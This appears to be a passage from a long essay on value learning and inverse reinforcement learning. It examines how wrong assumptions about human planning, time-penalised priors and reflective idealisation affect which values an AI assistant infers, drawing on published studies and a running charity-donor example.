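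A designer who applies the Levin prior to whole programs must also decide what counts as one program. If each budget has its own program, larger budgets incur larger penalties. If a single program sums over every budget up to $2^{20}$ steps, it runs for as long as its largest search. Its time penalty is then 20 bits whether the person thought for one step or a million, so the learner can compare budgets fairly. But a heuristic model, in which the person doesn't reason at all, takes one step and incurs none of those 20 bits, so it keeps its time advantage over the whole family of reasoner models even when the learner estimates the budget.

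Jacob and colleagues come closest to removing the designer's influence, because they learn a separate distribution of budgets for each group of people. The learner's starting odds that a new donor compares charities would then depend on how often others in her group do. But the learner can estimate that frequency only if the group has faced choices that reveal who compares. If all its members have only answered their letters, the data fit many combinations of budgets and values, and which one the learner favours depends on the designer's starting assumptions.

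## What happens to the inferred values when the learner misjudges how people think?

A learner that overestimates how much thought went into a choice treats people's mistakes as things they want. A learner that underestimates it treats a considered choice as a habit, or infers that the person wanted whatever the choice brought them immediately.

### One choice and two errors

Suppose another donor gives \$50 a month to one of two charities. The food bank would use her gift to feed one family this month. The clinic fund would use it to treat three patients next month, and it sends every donor a tote bag immediately. Feeding the family is worth 1 to her. The learner starts with three equally likely hypotheses about the rest of her values. If she cares about the patients, a gift to the clinic is worth 3 to her next month. If she wants the bag, the gift is worth 2 to her now. If she wants neither,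 it is worth nothing to her.

She may look only at what her gift does this month, or she may consider next month too. Either way, she picks the option that looks better to her nine times out of ten. The table gives the probability that she chooses the clinic.

| What she wants | If she looks only at this month | If she considers next month too |
|---|---|---|
| To help the patients | 10% | 90% |
| The bag | 90% | 90% |
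| Neither | 10% | 10% |

First, suppose she wants to help the patients but looks only at this month, and she gives to the food bank three times in a row. A learner that assumes she looks ahead calculates the probability of those gifts as $0.1^3 = 0.001$ if she wants to help the patients and $0.9^3 = 0.729$ if she wants neither. Its estimate of the chance that she wants to help the patients falls from one in three to about one in 730. A learner that knew she looks only at this month would put that chance at about 50 percent and nearly rule out that she wants the bag.

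Now suppose she wants to help the patients and does look ahead, so she gives to the clinic three times. A learner that assumes she looks only at this month assigns a 99.7 percent probability to her wanting the bag. If it also allows for the possibility that she ticks the same box every month out of habit, it splits its probability between her wanting the bag and her wanting nothing. A learner with a correct model of her planning would split its probability between the patients and the bag, and could learn more by offering her the clinic without the bag.

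The two errors harm her differently. After the first, the assistant repeats her own mistake by giving to the food bank every month, and she loses 2 units each time. After the second, the assistant gives to the clinic to get the bag, which does no harm until another fund offers a nicer bag but treats nobody. The assistant then gives to that fund instead.

A time penalty makes the learner more likely to infer wrongly that a person ignores next month, and less likely to infer wrongly that they consider it, because a model that considers next month takes longer to run. Whether the penalty changes the learner's conclusion depends on how the two models compare in length and running time.

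*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a more familiar example. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but has underestimated the work and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes noisy rationality could infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. A learner that assumes a weakness for short-term rewards could infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

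### Which wrong planners still give a usable reward function?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors about the planner are harmless. They count an error as harmless if a learner that makes it, given unlimited data, will always infer a reward function with the same best policies as the real one.

A learner that assumes people are perfectly optimal has no such guarantee if they depart from optimality in any way. If it assumes noisy rationality instead, the guarantee holds as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. The person can make many mistakes in hard situations and few in easy ones. But if the learner must also rank all the other policies correctly, the only thing it can get wrong about the person is $\beta$, the coefficient for how rational they are.

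Limits on thinking that only make people erratic therefore do little harm to the inferred values, unlike limits that make people reliably choose the worse option, as the donor does when she looks only at this month.

Skalse and Abate also considered the discount rate $\gamma$, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Assuming too low a rate is one way to underestimate how far ahead someone looks. In 2022 they proved that any error in $\gamma$ removes the guarantee. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even a small error can lead to a dissimilar reward function, which they had earlier presumed would not happen. They use a scale on which 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they are opposites. However small the error in $\gamma$, the learner can't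 guarantee any limit below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. If we picture reward functions as arrows, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and unrelated reward functions are 90 degrees apart.

The trouble comes from bonuses that cancel out. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score for situations, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The bonus for arriving somewhere cancels the charge for leaving it, so a person with discount rate $\gamma$ behaves as before, and a learner can't detect the addition. Now suppose the learner assumes a rate of 0.95 and the real rate is 0.96. Additions that the learner regards as harmless then leave an amount of $0.01 \times \Phi$ uncancelled at each visit. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some situation, that is 10 units, which could swamp real rewards of about 1.

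This is a worst case. A learner could exclude reward functions with enormous hidden bonuses, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates might avoid the problem if the true reward function is still among them.

They also prove that, for any planner whose output changes smoothly with the reward function, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead the learner to infer a reward function almost opposite to the real one. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it can happen when a person's preferences are very weak. Someone who barely prefers one charity to another gives to both almost equally often, so a slight miscount can reverse the inferred preference. That reversal counts as the worst possible mistake on the scale, but acting on it would do the person very little harm.

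*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from later in 2024, covers both wrong models of how people plan and the ambiguity about their values that remains even when the model is right.

### Simulated people with known biases

Typical errors can be much smaller than the worst case. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured typical errors on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function for certain. They altered the standard planning equation in eight ways, making some simulated people look only a few steps ahead, for example, and others too optimistic. In small random environments, the learner then had to work out which of 64 reward functions each simulated person had.

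When the learner treated a biased person as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. A noisily rational person would take that route only if the two rewards were almost equal, so the learner overestimates the nearby reward.

When the learner knew the bias, however, seven of the eight kinds of biased people could reveal more about their values than perfectly rational people did. Suppose someone always values charity A more than charity B, and the learner wants to know by how much. A perfectly rational person always picks A, so the learner can't tell how much better they think it is. A noisily rational person with $\beta = 1$ picks A 73 percent of the time if it is better by 1 unit and 88 percent if it is better by 2, so the learner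 can infer the amount from how often they pick A.

Short-sightedness can help the learner in the same way. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic. Each driver had one of four reward functions, so identifying the right one took 2 bits of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so the learner gained less than 0.01 bits. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the learner gained about 1 bit. A designer who correctly assumes that people plan only a short way ahead can therefore learn more about their values than if those people planned perfectly.

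In many cases, a learner with an inexact model of the bias still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This was true when it knew the kind of bias but not its strength, and when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a steep discount rate and a fixed limit on how far ahead someone looks. These results are consistent with the theorem about discount rates because none of the 64 possible reward functions in the random environments could include a huge bonus. Only three situations carried any reward, each with four possible values.

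Shah and colleagues had earlier tried to have the learner infer the bias from behaviour. They used a neural network as the planner and trained it on 8,000 demonstrations in grid mazes. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted and overconfident ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the learner needed further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in every maze. They also either gave the learner the real rewards for 7,000 of the mazes or started the network as a nearly optimal planner. Each score below is the reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

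| What the learner assumed or learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Demonstrators are optimal | 67.0 |
| Demonstrators are noisily rational | 79.7 |
| Learned planner, with real rewards for some mazes | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4 |
| Learned planner, with neither kind of help | 2.6 |

Learning the planner didn't help with every bias. For short-sighted demonstrators who made no random errors, the two assisted versions scored 81.0 and 82.6, while assuming the demonstrator was optimal scored 82.8. Shah and colleagues suggest that this assumption works well in such mazes as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square. Replacing an exact planner with a learned neural network also lowered the score, from 98.1 to about 87 with optimal demonstrators.

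The same experiments show that predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a learner has inferred the right values. Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested how well each learner predicted the demonstrators' moves. For optimal demonstrators, the learner without help predicted 72.4 percent of moves, more than any other learner, although its inferred reward function was almost worthless. The learner with the exact planner predicted only 25.7 percent, although its inferred reward function was nearly perfect. Several moves are often equally good in these mazes, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, but that doesn't explain why the learner with the worse reward function predicted more accurately.

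Later methods infer how much a person thinks instead of assuming it. The same problem now also arises when researchers study the preferences of language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an action in a repeated game can have different values under different assumptions about planning, even if preferences stay the same. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly notes that a single choice can fit different preferences, depending on the beliefs we assume.

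### Do language models expect too much of people?

A value learner built on a language model would start with that model's assumptions about how people decide. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in five models in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as \$5 for certain or an even chance of \$10, and asked the models to predict what a person would choose.

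When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of picking the gamble that pays more on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had done.

Someone who takes the certain \$5 may simply dislike risk, so departing from the rule is not always a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that the models predicted people would follow a particular standard of rationality, but not that the models overestimated how long people think.

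Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They showed the models pairs of decisions in which somebody had picked a set of sweets, and asked which decision was stronger evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 decisions correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with that of a model that assumes rational choice. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Users may therefore not notice when an assistant makes this error, because they would have drawn the same conclusion.

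A guessing game measures more directly how much reasoning the models predict in people. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and in the usual version the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 should say 33, and one who expects the others to say 33 should say 22. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of everyone else, they all say 0. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) studies language models in this game. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models overestimated the reasoning of both first-year students and experienced scientists, and often lost by guessing too low. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025.

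*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) similarly reports that language models choose numbers closer to the perfect reasoner's answer than people do, and that differences between models and people in such games persist across model generations. But a model could also give that answer by reproducing the textbook solution, without predicting how its opponents will play.

Other recent studies examine the models' own decisions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences but often rational ones in tasks about beliefs. These results don't show what assumptions the models make about how people decide. Nobody seems to have published a test like Liu and colleagues' on the much stronger models of late 2026.

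### People as short programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts such as "wait for the green light, then go". Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain a person's observed behaviour. ROTE then uses Bayes' theorem to weight the programs by how well they fit that behaviour, and runs the best ones to predict what the person will do next.

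ROTE's instructions are to write programs that are concise and quick to run, even if the person is really pursuing a sophisticated plan. This makes ROTE a practical method similar to using a prior that penalises program length and running time, although the main experiments don't isolate the effect of asking for speed.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where players move around walls and carry coloured blocks. ROTE predicted people's moves about as well as other people did, and better than the rival methods, one of which inferred goals and beliefs. It beat human predictors on some repetitive patterns, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but did much worse than them when the player was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

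The test favoured scripts because the ten players were told to act out ten behaviours that the researchers had written as programs. Even so, rigidly structured programs predicted the players less well than more flexible programs did. The results show that short programs can predict people who are following a script, but they don't show how much of ordinary life is scripted.

ROTE also predicts only actions. Jha and colleagues suggest that if a belief is just a disposition to act, a program that captures someone's dispositions has captured their beliefs. Even if that is true of beliefs, an assistant can't get the person's values from the program. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a parent will put every toy on a chair. A robot could copy the parent, but it wouldn't know whether the parent wants toys on chairs or wants a clear floor. If the parent wants a clear floor, a toy box would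 be better.

### Do neural reward models penalise time?

Developers of language models usually learn what people want with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. *From Weights to Words* (2026) explains that a reward model typically treats the value of an answer as a weighted sum of features the network has learned. Nobody seems to have measured whether reward models favour explanations of people's choices that are quick to compute, so we have to reason mostly from their architecture.

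A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same time whether the function it has learned needs six steps in a row or sixty. Its running time therefore doesn't favour the shorter calculation during training. But a single pass can't carry out a calculation that needs more steps in a row than the layers allow. The fixed number of layers therefore acts as a cap on time, with no penalty below the limit and an infinite one above it, whereas the Levin prior adds a penalty of one bit each time the running time doubles.

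The cap limits the number of sequential steps, not the total work. In the earlier example, a reasoner model could compare about a million sequences of moves in 20 rounds, which might fit within 80 layers. But the first round alone would need more than 500,000 comparisons in parallel, so the network could be too narrow to run this model of a person even if it is deep enough.

The planner that Shah and colleagues trained had a similar cap. It repeated its planning step ten times, and each repetition passed information only between nearby squares. On a 14-by-14 grid, it could miss a distant reward that the demonstrator was heading for, which may have contributed to its lower scores.

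A model that reasons before it judges can exceed the cap, because each word it writes allows another pass through the layers. If the designer then penalizes each word, a time penalty returns, and a fixed penalty per word grows linearly, like the linear-time penalty $KT$.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested language models with and without step-by-step reasoning, though not as reward models. With reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the rule of choosing the option with the highest average payoff rose from 0.28 to 0.94, while the correlation with people's real choices rose only from 0.48 to 0.61. Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities on some problems.

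We would expect this pattern if a shortage of computation had led the models to treat people as simpler than they are. Another, more ordinary explanation is that written working makes it easier to multiply payoffs by probabilities, and a model that has just worked out the best answer may offer it as a prediction of what people do. Extra reasoning also affects models' own decisions unevenly. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that, across eight models, extra reasoning reduced losses from poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor information-gathering by only 3.0.

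A reward model can treat raters' mistakes as preferences, however many layers it has. The usual training method assumes noisy rationality, meaning that raters choose what they value apart from random errors. If hurried raters consistently favour the more confident of two answers, the reward model will therefore score confidence as something they value. Extra layers may help it predict these judgments more accurately, but they don't help it identify the judgments as mistakes.

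## Do the values lie in what people do or in what they would conclude on reflection?

Suppose a learner had a perfect model of the donor's thinking, including her boredom with comparisons and the influence of the letter on her table. It could predict both her next gift and what she would think of it after a month's reflection. If the two conflict, an assistant can't determine from the model alone which one to serve. Many philosophers would choose her reflective view, which takes much longer to compute.

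### Decisions and volitions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. A friend who handed him box A would not really be helping.

Philosophers had already developed similar ideas. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Rawls used the method to look for principles of justice, but others have applied it more widely. Richard Brandt (1979) counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version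 of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a sick, dehydrated traveller called Lonnie craves milk, but a better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids.

Yudkowsky's procedure is based on what people would want if, besides having different information, they could think faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. For instance, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but prefer a much simpler method after another week's thought. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the result as the output of a function that extends a person's present way of making decisions.

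If the donor gives because she cares about poverty, reflection mostly improves her choice of charity. The case is harder if she gives for the satisfaction of answering someone's request. After a year of reading about child mortality, she might conclude that the children matter more than that satisfaction. A learner could infer her present reward function perfectly and still miss this conclusion, because she hasn't reached it yet.

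### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett developed a measure that helps here, called logical depth. It is the amount of computation needed to produce an object from a nearly shortest description (Bennett 2012, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*). A string of coin flips is shallow, because the quickest way to produce it is to copy it out. An object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than $d$ steps could be shortened by at least $s$ bits. Bennett treats those $s$ bits as ad hoc assumptions that anyone claiming the object had a quick origin would have to make.

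The conclusions of a long reflection might be deep in this sense. "Start with the donor as she is and let her think for $2^{50}$ steps" is a short instruction, but carrying it out takes about 1.1 quadrillion steps. If each step took her brain ten milliseconds, she would need about 357,000 years, while a computer doing a billion steps per second would need 13 days. The table shows the time penalty for reflections of different lengths.

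| Uninterrupted reflection | Steps | Penalty under $S_{Kt}$ | Penalty at one bit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours | 1.1 million | 20 bits | 1.1 million bits |
| One week | 60 million | 26 bits | 60 million bits |
| Eighty years | 250 billion | 38 bits | 250 billion bits |
| 357,000 years | $2^{50}$ | 50 bits | 1.1 quadrillion bits |

Under $S_{Kt}$, the longest reflection carries the same penalty as 50 extra bits of program, which would store about six letters of ordinary text. Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, it carries the same penalty as 25 extra bits. The linear penalty is larger than the length of any program a learner could plausibly store.

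Suppose the donor has actually reflected for $2^{50}$ steps, and the record contains her verdicts on many pairs of charities. Given a model of the donor before she reflected, a learner could explain the verdicts by adding a 100-bit instruction to reflect, or by listing them at one bit each. Without a time penalty, the reflective explanation becomes shorter after 100 verdicts. Under $S_{Kt}$, it scores better after 150, if one reflection settles all the verdicts and reading the list takes negligible time. The logarithmic penalty therefore changes the learner's choice only for records with between 100 and 150 verdicts. Under a linear penalty, the list would score better until the record contained about a quadrillion verdicts.

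Bennett's definition keeps depth, $d$, separate from the strength of the evidence for it, $s$, because he regards any fixed rate for trading one against the other as arbitrary. A prior with a time penalty must include such a rate.

Long reflection doesn't always produce a deep conclusion. If the donor thinks for decades and decides to "give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar", a learner can write that down in a few words without repeating her reflection. The learner still has to find out which charity that is, but this may take much less time than the reflection did.

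### Running the reflection afterwards

The donor has not actually reflected for $2^{50}$ steps, so her record contains no conclusions from that reflection. Bennett calls an object ambitious if it would start a long computation when fed to a computer. Such an object determines the computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out, and may itself be shallow. A model of the donor combined with an instruction to reflect is ambitious.

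The learner can therefore separate two tasks. It first looks for the best model $m$ of the donor as she is, and then applies a reflection procedure $E$ to that model:

$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \; P(D \mid m)\,\frac{2^{-\ell(m)}}{t(m)}, \qquad V = E(\hat{m}).$$

Here $D$ is her record, $t(m)$ is the time the model takes to account for it, and $V$ is the set of values the assistant will serve. The $2^{50}$ steps of reflection belong to $E$. Someone has to pay to run them, but they don't make any explanation of her gifts less probable, so they don't affect which model the learner chooses.

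Yudkowsky's proposal has this structure. His procedure, which he calls a "dynamic", takes knowledge of Fred's mind as its input. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) also separates a description of a person's brain from a description of the idealised environment in which that person would think. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. Christiano did not think his version adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but it shows that a designer can define a goal by a very long computation without expecting a machine to complete it. The machine can try to predict the result, just as we can predict that Fred would choose box B without simulating his brain.

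The separation fails if the designer also applies the time penalty to the choice of goal, because running time would then settle a moral question. "Serve what she wants now" and "serve what she would want after $2^{50}$ steps" can share one model of the donor, so they predict exactly the same gifts. $S_{Kt}$ would favour her present wants by $2^{50}$ to 1, and no record of her behaviour could change those odds.

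The first task may also produce a model that can't reflect. If $\hat{m}$ contains only the rule "give to whichever charity asked last", running it for $2^{50}$ steps produces the same rule. To extrapolate the donor's values, the learner needs a model of how she responds to arguments, notices conflicts and changes her mind. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that we lack a theory of what can become wise and how it relates to models of a person, and that Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't supply one.

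A learner can arrive at a model like this even without a time penalty. Suppose the part of the program that describes how the donor reconsiders takes 200 bits, and she never reconsiders in the recorded period. That part never runs, so it adds nothing to the running time. A learner would leave it out because of its length, even with a pure description-length prior. The time penalty matters once she does reconsider, because the program must then run that part to predict her choice. Three hours of reconsidering would add up to 20 bits, which the evidence from a few such occasions might or might not outweigh.

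Bennett's slow growth law helps explain how people can act quickly on conclusions reached long before. It states that a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. His example is a flask of sterile nutrient, which won't quickly become a culture of bacteria unless somebody adds a bacterium. One is enough, because it already contains the results of a long evolution. Similarly, a donor who grew up in an old moral tradition may need only seconds to apply a principle that took centuries to work out.

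### Is there a rational agent inside?

All of this assumes that longer and better thinking would lead a person to some definite set of values. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that we have no general reason to believe this. It criticises a method in economics that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. According to the paper, this method models each of us as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

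In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of \$3.12, but students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at \$7.12. Suppose an assistant can get \$5 for a typical student's mug. It should sell the mug if the first figure reflects what the student really wants, and keep it if the second does. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake.

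More reflection might not settle what a person values. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominent on the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit would be, but his reasons may still not determine which is better overall. He could then take whichever is at the front without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. In that case, even $2^{50}$ steps of reflection would end in a tie, and the position of the cake would determine his choice, as it does Joe's.

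Infante and colleagues also doubt that psychology supports the idea of an inner agent. The deliberate system 2 evolved later than the automatic system 1, and they suggest that it may mainly help the older system with difficult problems. If so, we can't assume, as Peysakhovich does, that system 2 has a complete set of preferences of its own.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can identify Joe's real preference without supposing that he has an inner agent. Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, so on Hausman's view he really prefers fruit. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answers that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he might have regretted not being able to afford it. Asking Joe which version is his true self may not help, since his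 answer could depend on where we ask him.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists' method in another way. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, economists can look for a coherent set of preferences without claiming that anyone has a perfect reasoner hidden inside them. But several sets may be equally coherent. For example, a student could consistently value the mug at either \$3.12 or \$7.12.

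The behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that the mind has no hidden depths and that we improvise our beliefs and desires when we need them. He cites experiments in which people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces and the experimenter secretly handed them the other one. Most didn't notice, and many then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Evidence that people plan several moves ahead in games doesn't refute Chater, because people can do a lot of computing without having stored values to uncover.

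If this view is right, the donor has no deeper values that a time penalty could obscure, so a heuristic model that includes the effects of context may capture everything she wants. But an assistant would still have to decide what to do, and its decision could affect what she wants. If it puts the latest letter on top of the pile, she will want to answer it, but if it puts a comparison of charities there, she may want something else. Sugden's answer, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to give people more opportunities to get whatever they might want, rather than to work out what they should want.

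The argument also applies to some choices much more than others. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it buys the same energy on a needlessly expensive tariff, because price ranks the tariffs independently of the household's perceptions. The donor's choice between two malaria charities could be similar, if she wants to save lives and one charity saves twice as many per dollar. Her choice between a malaria charity and a theatre is more like the choice between fruit and cake.

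An assistant also doesn't need to find a hidden self to treat some of her answers as more reliable than others. Suppose she reads the same comparison on ten evenings, in different moods and with the charities in a different order each time, and picks the same charity on nine of them. She may have improvised every answer, but the assistant has a much better reason to rely on this choice than on one that changes with what came in the post. Chater himself thinks people build new answers on earlier ones, which would give their choices some consistency.

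### Preferences that people construct

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree that preferences are not basic, but think that people construct them from their values and reasons for acting, which a learner can study. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The donor might first judge how effective, trustworthy and local each charity is, then weigh these judgments against one another, and finally act. Sometimes the second stage produces no ranking. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good either.

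A heuristic model could match all the donor's past gifts and still omit those first judgments. If a new kind of charity wrote to her and she had time to think, a model that included those judgments could predict what she would say for and against it, while the rule about the latest letter could predict only that she would give.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour a kind of time penalty. They recommend assuming that people make good use of limited mental resources, and modelling this as a prior over computation time. They think this assumption, unlike a preference for simplicity, may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. But a time penalty alone doesn't exclude the degenerate decompositions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a learner must also restrict the possible utility functions.

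Their approach would give more weight to decisions people made after longer deliberation. A time penalty on the learner's explanations often has the opposite effect, because those decisions are the slowest to reproduce. A designer could use the time penalty to predict what the donor does and the deliberation weighting to decide which of her choices to trust.

They also suggest that a utility function is a less plausible account of someone's preferences if it is too hard to compute, which would put a time penalty on the values themselves. One of their examples is a preference for road networks on which a travelling salesperson could visit every town below a certain cost, which is very hard to check. They accept that a person could hold such a preference, and Fred's case suggests why. He can want the box with the diamond without knowing which box that is. The donor can likewise want her money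 to do as much good as possible, even if no brain could calculate how. Her want is short and takes almost no time to state, so a learner should penalise her for the calculations she does, not for those needed to satisfy her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some merit in serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed, but don't think this deals with every change in what people want. For example, somebody who takes up an art form may come to value it without having been mistaken before. They also find it unclear how to put Yudkowsky's proposal into practice. The donor could reach different conclusions on reflection depending on what she read first, and any decision about which conclusions count as improvements is another normative assumption.

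They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. Such an assistant admits when it is uncertain, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and lets people's values change without manipulating them. It might show the donor a comparison of charities, explain why it thinks she would care, and leave the decision to her. The assistant still needs value learning to work out each user's preferences, and one that saw the donor only as a follower of rules might never think to show her the comparison.

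Yudkowsky similarly thinks that human helpers shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. He allows a powerful AI to extrapolate further, but thinks the conclusions should carry less weight as they become harder to explain to the person as they are now. Instructions to do something should lose weight faster than warnings against it. If the extrapolation becomes too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing. An assistant can check a three-hour extrapolation by giving the donor the comparison and a free evening, but it can't check a $2^{50}$-step extrapolation this way, and she might not understand the answer.
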